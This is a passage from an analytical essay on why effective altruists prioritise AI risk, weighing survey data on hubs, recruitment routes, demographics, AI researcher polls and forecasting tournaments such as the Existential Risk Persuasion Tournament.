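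Differences between countries are small and have changed over time. In Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 20.3% of American respondents made AI their top priority, close to the 19.3% for the whole sample. The figure was 21.6% in Germany, which has no hub comparable to the Bay Area, and 14.0% in the United Kingdom. By 2024 the British were slightly ahead of the Americans, with a mean 0.18 points higher in *EA Survey 2024* on the measure that subtracts near-term from long-term ratings. The standard deviation in each country was about 1, so if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen British respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 55% of the time. AI itself also ranked relatively higher in the United Kingdom.

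The two surveys used different measures, but the reversal suggests that country is a proxy for other differences between members. In 2018, almost half of British respondents had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which has historical ties to global poverty, and Americans were more likely than others to belong to LessWrong. In 2024, 41% of British respondents rated themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 24% of Americans. Given the link between engagement and concern, this difference alone could explain a gap of only 0.18.

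### How a small hub could still matter

The Bay Area calculation counts only the people who live there and assumes that members elsewhere would hold the same views if the hub had never existed, which may well be false. Suppose that without essays, grants and job offers from the Bay Area, only 30% of members elsewhere would have rated AI highly in 2017, instead of 44.6%. The hub would then have been responsible for about 15 points of the overall figure, even though removing its residents from the data lowers that figure by 0.7 points.

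Hubs seem to have had more than their share of influential members. In 2019 almost a third of the most engaged respondents lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, compared with about a fifth of all respondents who named a city. Up to half of those who joined in the earliest years lived in the main hubs, compared with about a tenth of recent joiners. Part of the difference in engagement comes from the engagement scale, because its top level mentions working at an effective altruist organisation and most cities don't have one. But people in those jobs also write the introductory material, organise the conferences and decide who gets a grant.

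AE Studio's results suggest that members overestimate how much other members care about AI. Respondents predicted that the community would rate AI and existential risk 4.43 out of 5 on average for how promising they were as causes, but the actual average was 3.84. They also expected more than 40% to agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about 25% did. AE Studio noted that funding matched these predictions more closely than members' actual views, and suggested that members were mistaking large funders' priorities for the community's. Newcomers who want to fit in, or who defer to what others seem to believe, could therefore be swayed by a consensus that is weaker than it appears.

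If hubs work this way, their effect on other members is persuasion. They would contribute to selection only if their reputation for caring about AI also affected who joined or left. We can't estimate the size of either effect from the survey, because members everywhere read the same websites, so there is no comparison group outside the hubs' reach.

### LessWrong and 80,000 Hours

How members came to the movement and which of its websites they use predict their views of AI better than their country does. The table shows some of the larger associations Rethink Charity found in the 2019 survey after adjusting for gender, age and other variables. "Times" refers to the odds of a higher rating, and "points" to the change in the probability of choosing a cause when respondents could pick only one.

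| Connection | Outcome | Association (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong member | AI as a top priority | 2.5 times (1.8–3.4) |
| Came through 80,000 Hours | higher rating of AI | 1.9 times (1.5–2.4) |
| LessWrong member | chose the long-term future | +20 points (13–27) |
| Had 80,000 Hours coaching | chose the long-term future | +15 points (7–23) |
| Came through The Life You Can Save | chose global poverty | +16 points (7–25) |
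| Came through Giving What We Can | chose global poverty | +10 points (5–15) |

Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in percentages they describe. If 20% of people outside LessWrong make AI a top priority, their odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 4, or 38%, for LessWrong members. From the same 20%, the figure for people who came through 80,000 Hours would be 32%. Rethink Charity thought its estimates were probably too high, partly because the variables overlap so much. Its models also left most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

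The last two rows show that some routes also predict a lower priority for AI. People who came through The Life You Can Save, which encourages giving to charities that fight global poverty, tended to prioritise poverty. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities likewise found that people who became involved through Giving What We Can were less likely to put AI first, while those who came through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact were more likely to.

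These routes only partly fit the critics' claim that the movement worries about AI because it recruits white men in technology. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. But women were more likely than men to have heard of it through a personal contact or 80,000 Hours (19.5% against 14.3% for 80,000 Hours). Non-white respondents were also more likely than white respondents to have come through 80,000 Hours. Recruiting more people through 80,000 Hours could therefore make the movement both more diverse and more worried about AI.

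Changes in the routes of entry also explain little of the growth in concern. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of respondents who said LessWrong was important in getting them involved fell from 44% to about 20%, while the share naming 80,000 Hours rose from about 20% to 59%. If LessWrong adds 18 points to the share putting AI first and 80,000 Hours adds 12, as in the example above, the first change would lower the overall share by a little over 4 points and the second would raise it by a little under 5, nearly cancelling out. This calculation treats LessWrong membership as a route of entry and assumes that the 2019 associations held throughout the decade. 80,000 Hours may have become more persuasive about AI since then, in which case it would have contributed more.

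### Whether these routes select for belief

Both sites presented the case for AI risk to readers who had not yet joined effective altruism. Some LessWrong readers must have accepted the case there and joined afterwards, already worried. In a study of effective altruists, this counts as selection on belief, but LessWrong may have persuaded these people, since they could have arrived there with no opinion about AI.

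Selection on traits probably plays a part as well. Among 2019 respondents who reported their experience, 14% of LessWrong members had a background in machine learning, compared with 9% overall. A site about reasoning and technology will attract people who might have found the case for AI risk convincing wherever they met it. Some people also join LessWrong only after effective altruists have told them about it, so membership doesn't show that the site was their route into effective altruism.

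People who come to 80,000 Hours for career advice may have no view on AI, but they then read that it is among the most pressing problems to work on. Those who accept this before they think of themselves as effective altruists enter the EA Survey as newcomers who already believed it, while those who accept it later count as members who changed their minds. The coaching result is even harder to interpret, because people who want to work on AI may be more likely to ask for coaching.

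In 2019, Rethink Charity found that members of the groups it asked about, including LessWrong and the EA Forum, tended to report changing their main cause more often than non-members did. This is evidence against the idea that these communities only attract people who are already convinced. If they did, members would have settled on their present priority before joining and would change cause less often than non-members. However, the finding covers changes between all causes and doesn't show how many LessWrong members moved towards AI.

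80,000 Hours could test this directly at fairly low cost. It could ask new readers to rate several causes before they had read anything, vary at random which problem they saw first, and ask them again six months later. The first ratings would show what people believed on arrival, and comparing the groups' later ratings would show how the problem they saw first affected their views. It would be difficult to get second ratings from people who never came back, but without them the results would leave out those who left, as every survey of those who stayed does.

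### Whether moving to the Bay Area raises people's estimates

Sempere thought that people who moved to the Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI. The 2017 gap fits this claim, but it would also appear if nobody changed their mind after moving. People who are already worried have more reason to move there, because many AI safety jobs are there, and people who are tired of the local preoccupation with AI have a reason to leave. A reader of the 2018 results described a running joke among Australian members about a "brain drain" to the United States and Britain, especially for jobs at effective altruist organisations.

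Asking people about AI before and after they moved would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show that moving made them more concerned. Concern rose almost everywhere in the movement over the past decade, so most movers would probably have become more worried wherever they lived. Someone's concern might also have been growing for months before they decided to move.

The comparison group should therefore be people who wanted to move and couldn't, for example because they were refused a visa or narrowly missed a place on a fellowship. Suppose that 60% of each group rated AI highly at the start, and that two years later 75% of those who moved and 70% of those who stayed do. Of the movers' 15-point rise, 10 points would have come anyway, so only the other 5 can be attributed to the place and support Sempere. Fellowships that chose at random among equally good applicants would make the comparison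 more reliable. Following people who leave the Bay Area would also help. If their concern fades once they have new colleagues and friends, social pressure probably had something to do with it, because a belief that rests on arguments should persist after they leave.

The EA Survey can't yet supply this evidence. It records respondents' country of origin, and *EA Survey 2024* reports that 12.4% of those living in the United States and 34.1% of those in the United Kingdom had come from elsewhere. Analysts could compare Germans who went abroad with Germans who stayed, but they wouldn't know what either group believed before the emigrants left. The samples are also small. About 120 respondents lived in the Bay Area in 2024, and the survey team can match only about a quarter of respondents between waves, so the recent arrivals it could follow would probably number in the low tens at most.

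Even if researchers measured how much moving to the Bay Area raises people's estimates of AI risk, they would still need to explain why. Newcomers meet others who worry about AI, but they also meet engineers who build the systems and may know things that haven't been published, and either could raise their estimates. To separate these effects, researchers could ask newcomers for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how well the next models will score on a particular test. If moving made people more alarmed and their forecasts more accurate, they would probably have learned something about the technology. If it made them more alarmed but their forecasts no more accurate, the influence of worried peers would be the likelier explanation.

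## Whether similar people outside the community share the concern

Comparing members with each other reveals little about the effect of traits that nearly all of them share, so a fair test of the critics' second premise has to look at people outside the community. If being young, male, highly educated or technically trained raises concern about AI independently of the evidence, outsiders with those traits should be more worried than outsiders without them.

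Most poll questions about AI measure general worry, for instance about jobs, misinformation or the speed of change, while a few ask about human extinction. People can have either concern without the other. Someone can dread losing her job to a chatbot, for example, and find talk of extinction silly.

### General worry

American women worry about AI more than American men do. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports this gap in expectations for the next 20 years. In a Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause in some AI research. In the EA Survey, however, men have rated AI higher as a cause in the years when the analysts found a difference.

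Age differences in concern about AI also used to be evidence against the critics' view. The table shows the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
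| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2022, younger effective altruists favoured long-term causes such as AI more than older ones did, while Americans under 30 were 16 points less likely than pensioners to be concerned about AI. Young Americans have since become nearly as concerned as older ones. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason, as Generation Z was the most pessimistic group about employment in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But young adults are also more hopeful in some ways. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 45% of those under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over.

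The best evidence on technical training is an older report on American opinion, GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), which found more support for developing AI among people with programming experience, high earners, Democrats and people without a religion. Apart from the high income, these traits roughly describe a typical effective altruist. People can support developing AI and still fear it, and plenty of people who work on AI safety want AI to exist eventually. Still, if a technical background by itself made people anxious about AI, one would expect programmers to be warier of building it.

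### Belief in extinction

Many Americans say AI could end humanity. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 American registered voters polled in May and June 2026 called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2% expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Rounding makes this figure imprecise, but it is barely above the 6% of all voters who named AI. So effective altruists may be less unusual in thinking that AI could kill everyone than in ranking AI near the top of their concerns for that reason.

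It is hard to know how seriously to take such answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. Estimates fell sharply when the question gave example odds for other unlikely events. The percentage who "believe in" extinction therefore depends heavily on the question, so two polls with different wordings can't be compared, though comparing groups within one poll is safer.

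A YouGov survey of 1,110 American adults from late 2024, as summarised by the marketing site MarketingProfs, found that 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%. This fits the idea that exposure raises concern, but people's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable and the group was probably small. If a tenth of the sample claimed to know a great deal, the margin of error on the 49% would be about nine points.

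In 2023, pollsters asked Americans about a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people in every age group supported it, but adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. One would expect the opposite if youth made people fear extinction from AI.

When Rethink Priorities asked British adults about threats to humanity's existence, 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% mentioned nuclear weapons. The British figure for AI is far lower than the American ones partly because respondents had to think of AI themselves.

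### The closest match in the public

The ideal comparison would be between members and, say, men under 40 with technical degrees. Pollsters rarely publish results for groups that narrow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, breaks down answers by party, AI use and age, but only one at a time.

Sample size is the main obstacle. A poll of 1,100 American adults includes about 540 men. Perhaps 200 of them are under 40, and 75 of those are graduates. If a quarter of the graduates studied a technical subject, 19 people are left, and the margin of error on their answers is about 22 points either way. Jain's much larger poll would include about 50 such people, with a margin of about 14 points.

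The questions also differ, because the EA Survey asks for a priority rating and none of the public polls described here do. A pollster could put the survey's five-point scale to the public, replacing "by EAs" with "by charities", and make sure the sample includes a few hundred young technical graduates. Until someone does, we can't say whether such people would give AI a 4 or a 5 as often as community members do.

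### The white male effect

Research on other hazards also gives reason to doubt that being white and male makes people worry. White men in the United States tend to rate many hazards as less serious than women and people of colour do, a pattern called the white male effect. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found it in a national survey. Earlier work had traced most of the difference to about 30% of white men, who rated the risks as extremely low. Kahan and colleagues (2007) linked the effect to men who favour hierarchy and individualism, and argued that these men play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities their status depends on, such as industry or gun ownership.

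On Kahan's account, the low risk ratings come from a minority of white men who hold the outlook he describes. Most effective altruists are left of centre and very few are likely to hold that outlook, so if he is right, we shouldn't expect much of an effect among them. If white men in general gave low ratings, a mostly white and male movement should underrate AI risk, which is the reverse of what the critics claim.

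The gender gap in general worry fits the white male effect, but it isn't a full test. For that, pollsters would have to show that white men differ from other men as well as from women, and on extinction specifically. Other results fit less well. Men in the British survey were substantially more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons, so they don't overlook every hazard. (Mentioning a threat may reflect what people read about more than how serious they think it is.)

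Kahan's explanation also suggests that people whose careers depend on AI would be especially likely to play down its dangers. Surveys of the people who build AI can test this.

### AI researchers

Like many effective altruists, AI researchers have a technical background, and a higher proportion of them are men. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and only around one in ten were women (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

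Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each saw one of three wordings of the question. The median estimate was 5% for two wordings and 10% for the third, which specified an inability to control AI systems. The means were higher, at 14–19%, because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the wording, 41–51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

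These remain the latest results from the series. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, lists the results of a 2024 wave as "coming soon".

Most AI researchers, who work in a technical and mostly male profession, put some weight on catastrophe, but they don't prioritize it as effective altruists do. After reading a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Researchers generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority than it gets now, but this isn't comparable to the 70% of effective altruists who gave AI a 4 or a 5, because a researcher could want to double a very small safety budget and still think malaria deserves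 far more.

The trend is more informative. The share of researchers who wanted safety research prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while AI's rating in the EA Survey was also rising. The movement doesn't choose who publishes at these conferences, so recruitment into effective altruism can't explain the researchers' shift. Both groups may have been responding to the same progress in AI, or to the same publicity.

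Differences between kinds of researcher were mostly small.

| Comparison | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|
| First degree in Asia, against Europe or North America | median 10% against 5% |
| Industry against academia | median 5% in both |
| Much thought about AI's social impact, against little | median 9% against 5% |
| At least 20 years in their field, against all respondents | 48% against 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5% |
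| Women against men | women expected extreme outcomes less, both good and bad |

Researchers who studied in Asia gave higher estimates, which counts against the view that AI risk is a preoccupation of white Westerners. The median was the same in industry and academia, which doesn't suggest that people play down the danger when their employers profit from AI, although academics also have careers in AI to protect. Women had more moderate expectations, which fits the critics' view slightly better. But the sample included so few women that the men's median is close to the overall median, so it can't be far above 5%.

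There is less evidence on subfields. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the conferences they had surveyed before and those from newly added ones. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% of whom agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The linguists judged whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how probable it was, so their answers can't be compared directly with the medians.

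### Researchers who didn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers the 2023 survey reached took part, and those who didn't may think differently. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, so correcting for region would probably raise the estimates a little.

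Earlier surveys had similar gaps. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), men were 92% of respondents and 84% of a sample of non-respondents, and respondents had fewer citations on average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, found a smaller gap in the share of men, 91% against 89%.

These checks cover traits, but the main worry is that people's beliefs affected whether they responded. This is known to have happened at least once. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Concerned researchers may have been more willing to take part, particularly if they knew that the organisers had ties to the AI safety community.

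AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that payments of $50 gave everyone a reason to answer, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of very advanced AI. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction.

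How much could non-response matter? Overall, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. If 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be

(0.15 × 58%) + (0.85 × 49%) = 50%.

If the share giving 5% or more were nine points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, there would therefore no longer be a majority. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If all of those would have answered below 5% and the rest resembled respondents, 53% of all the researchers would still give 5% or more. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of all the researchers would do so. The claim that a large minority of researchers see a risk of at least 5% is therefore much safer than the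 claim that most do.

A University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers seems compatible with these findings, although Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from it that they mostly aren't concerned. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the reverse. Misinformation was the most common worry, at 77%. But people can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a real chance of disaster. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so it is no better protected against non-response bias.

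### Knowing the arguments

If technical training doesn't explain much, familiarity with the case for AI risk might. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. They rated their familiarity with terms from machine learning and AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

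Most respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Familiarity with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) was associated with a larger difference on another question. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

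Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who find the case for AI risk weak have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

Safety researchers are an obvious example of this selection, since people seldom choose the job unless they think the danger is real. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

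A group that small can produce much of the overall correlation. The safety researchers' agreement was about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above, and that among the other 91% familiarity and opinion were unrelated. The correlation in the whole sample would then be

0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × (−1.45) = −0.18,

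not far from the −0.23 that Field found. Repeating the analysis without safety researchers would show whether knowing the terms makes any difference among everyone else.

Field also tried to change people's minds by having each participant read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, split between the four texts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also much less exposure than most members of the community have had.

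Respondents who knew more about ordinary machine learning weren't more concerned about AI risk, and the most worried knew slightly less about it than the others. This is some evidence against both the critics who blame computer scientists for the concern and the defenders who attribute it to members' technical expertise.

### What this means for the critics' premise

In these surveys, the traits that critics mention most are only weakly or inconsistently linked to concern about AI. This suggests that being a young technical man is not enough to make someone anxious about it.

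Choosing to engage with the subject is associated with far larger differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard, using a question adapted from *Thousands of AI Authors*. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. Part of the gap could come from small changes to the question, from asking people to choose a range instead of a number, and from more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys. But no trait in the researchers' survey was associated with more than a doubling of the estimate.

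Critics could modify the premise to say that traits matter only in combination with certain values or with exposure to the argument. Suppose that among people who have never read the case for AI risk, 10% of programmers and 20% of others are seriously worried, while among those who have read it, 50% of programmers and 25% of others are. If only 5% of each group has read it, a poll of the public would find 12% of programmers and about 20% of others worried. In a movement where everyone has read it, programmers would be twice as likely to be worried as other members. Public polls therefore could not be used to infer the pattern inside the movement.

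The researchers' survey partly supports this version, since those who had thought a lot about AI's social impact gave a median of 9% instead of 5%. But their answers were still far from the Harvard audience's, and some of these respondents had presumably thought about the subject because they were already worried. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same material to people with different backgrounds who hadn't sought it out.

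## What happens when people not selected for the belief study the case

To test whether effective altruists agree about AI because doubters leave, researchers could pay people to study the arguments on both sides for weeks, recruiting them without regard to their opinions and recording their beliefs at the start and end. Unlike the listeners in Trammell's process, these participants would hear the whole case even if they found an early step weak. If they come to share the concern, the case can persuade people who didn't seek it out. If they don't, the agreement among effective altruists is probably due in good part to doubters having stopped listening.

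### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, it brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters earn that title by predicting things like who will win a foreign election, so they were not selected for their views on AI.

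*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The institute then merged these teams, and finally each team saw what the other teams had predicted. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words.

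Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It can't pay anyone in 2100, so for distant questions it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. But the main published estimates of extinction risk are the participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward.

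At the start, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. Over the following months, believers could make their case to the superforecasters, with prizes for doing it well. By the end, the experts' median had fallen to 3% and the superforecasters' to 0.38%. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate, which was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

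Even the experts may not have changed their minds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the quickest to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone being persuaded. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief, but thought those who left wouldn't have changed their views much anyway.

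The median is also a poor measure of persuasion. In the earlier head-count calculation, even the strong argument failed to convince the median listener. If the debate had converted a quarter of the superforecasters, their median might have risen only a little, and small downward revisions by the rest could have hidden the rise. The share who ended above 5%, say, would be a better measure of how many found the case convincing.

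### Who agreed to take part

The experts were far from a random sample of their professions. The institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. It also advertised on the EA Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 500 people applied. According to the tournament report, as quoted by a reader under the announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup.

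That difference could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose 42 of 100 experts have been to a meetup, and all 42 give higher estimates than the other 58. The median expert is then about the 50th lowest of those 58, near the top of that group. If nine of 100 superforecasters have been to a meetup, and they too give higher estimates than the rest, the median superforecaster is about the 50th lowest of the other 91, close to the middle. The two medians could be far apart even if experts and superforecasters outside effective altruism held exactly the same range of views. This is an extreme case, and the 42% covers experts on every topic, so the share among AI experts may have been different. But the difference in attendance means the tournament didn't cleanly compare knowledge of AI with skill at forecasting.

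Participants also selected themselves. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger suspected that some very worried experts had stayed away too, because they would rather work on reducing the dangers than spend 50 hours forecasting them. A commenter on the announcement suggested that giving up evenings to a tournament is normal for superforecasters but odd for specialists, so the specialists who agree may be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

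### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. Teams had a dozen or so members, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Karger, who followed the discussions, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

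The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study on AI alone in April and May 2023, and published it the next year as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study. Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

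| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

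The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' estimate hardly changed. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

The institute chose both the sceptics and the concerned participants for their beliefs. It picked the sceptics because they had given very low estimates in the tournament, and nine of the eleven were superforecasters. The concerned participants were recommended by effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The study shows that committed people on either side can spend weeks on the other side's case without adopting it, but it can't show what an undecided reader would conclude.

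Nearly all the participants, both sceptical and concerned, expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take for AI to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, the kind that loses listeners in Trammell's process.

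Several sceptics still considered themselves concerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks gave AI the largest share. People with estimates far below those of worried effective altruists can therefore agree with them about what deserves more money, which is closer to what the EA Survey's priority rating measures.

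### The step that superforecasters doubt

Another group of superforecasters read one detailed version of the case, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain and keep power in ways their developers didn't intend. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked them to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*).

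Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. The premises are that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build the relevant systems (65%), there are strong incentives to do so (80%), safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (40%), some systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%), this power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%), and that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%.

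Much of the difference lies in the last two premises. The superforecasters gave 5% for disempowerment, where Carlsmith had given 40%, and 40% for catastrophe, where Carlsmith had given 95%. Putting just those two numbers into Carlsmith's chain reduces the total to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.27%.

(This product is lower than the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%, but a group's typical answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its typical overall answer.) The reviewers therefore mainly doubted that dangerous systems would actually defeat humanity, and that this would be as bad as Carlsmith thought, which is partly a question of values.

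In a real audience, someone with these doubts might well read most of the case before giving up. They would be a useful critic, because their doubts are about politics, war and human resilience, where AI researchers have no special expertise.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that AI beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. All of these risk estimates are well above the tournament's 0.38%. Reading a long argument might have raised the reviewers' estimates, but the questions also covered more outcomes than extinction, and one can't separate the two effects without forecasts from before they read the report. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters.

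### Members of the public

Brief exposure to the arguments seemed to change people's views only a little in AI Impacts' informal survey of Americans and in Field's experiment with people who had a background in machine learning. Such small changes are hard to interpret because estimates depend so much on how the question is asked. During the tournament, the institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the same people answered again after seeing a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million.

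The respondents hadn't learned anything about AI. Some may have meant "very unlikely" all along without knowing how small a number that implied. Others may have just taken a number from the list they were shown. When the institute removed the least likely events from that list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger expected reference points to usually improve such forecasts, but the institute had not yet tried them on experts or superforecasters. Some of the gap between those two groups could also come from how comfortable each is with very small numbers.

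A persuasion experiment with a comparison group, like Field's, partly avoids this problem, because a difference between the groups would show that the argument raised people's concern even if we couldn't take the percentages literally.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

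| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But a general surprise about the speed of AI progress would affect all four, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to that from a single question.

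Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were worse on green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts had predicted faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. This is what one would expect if specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own subject.

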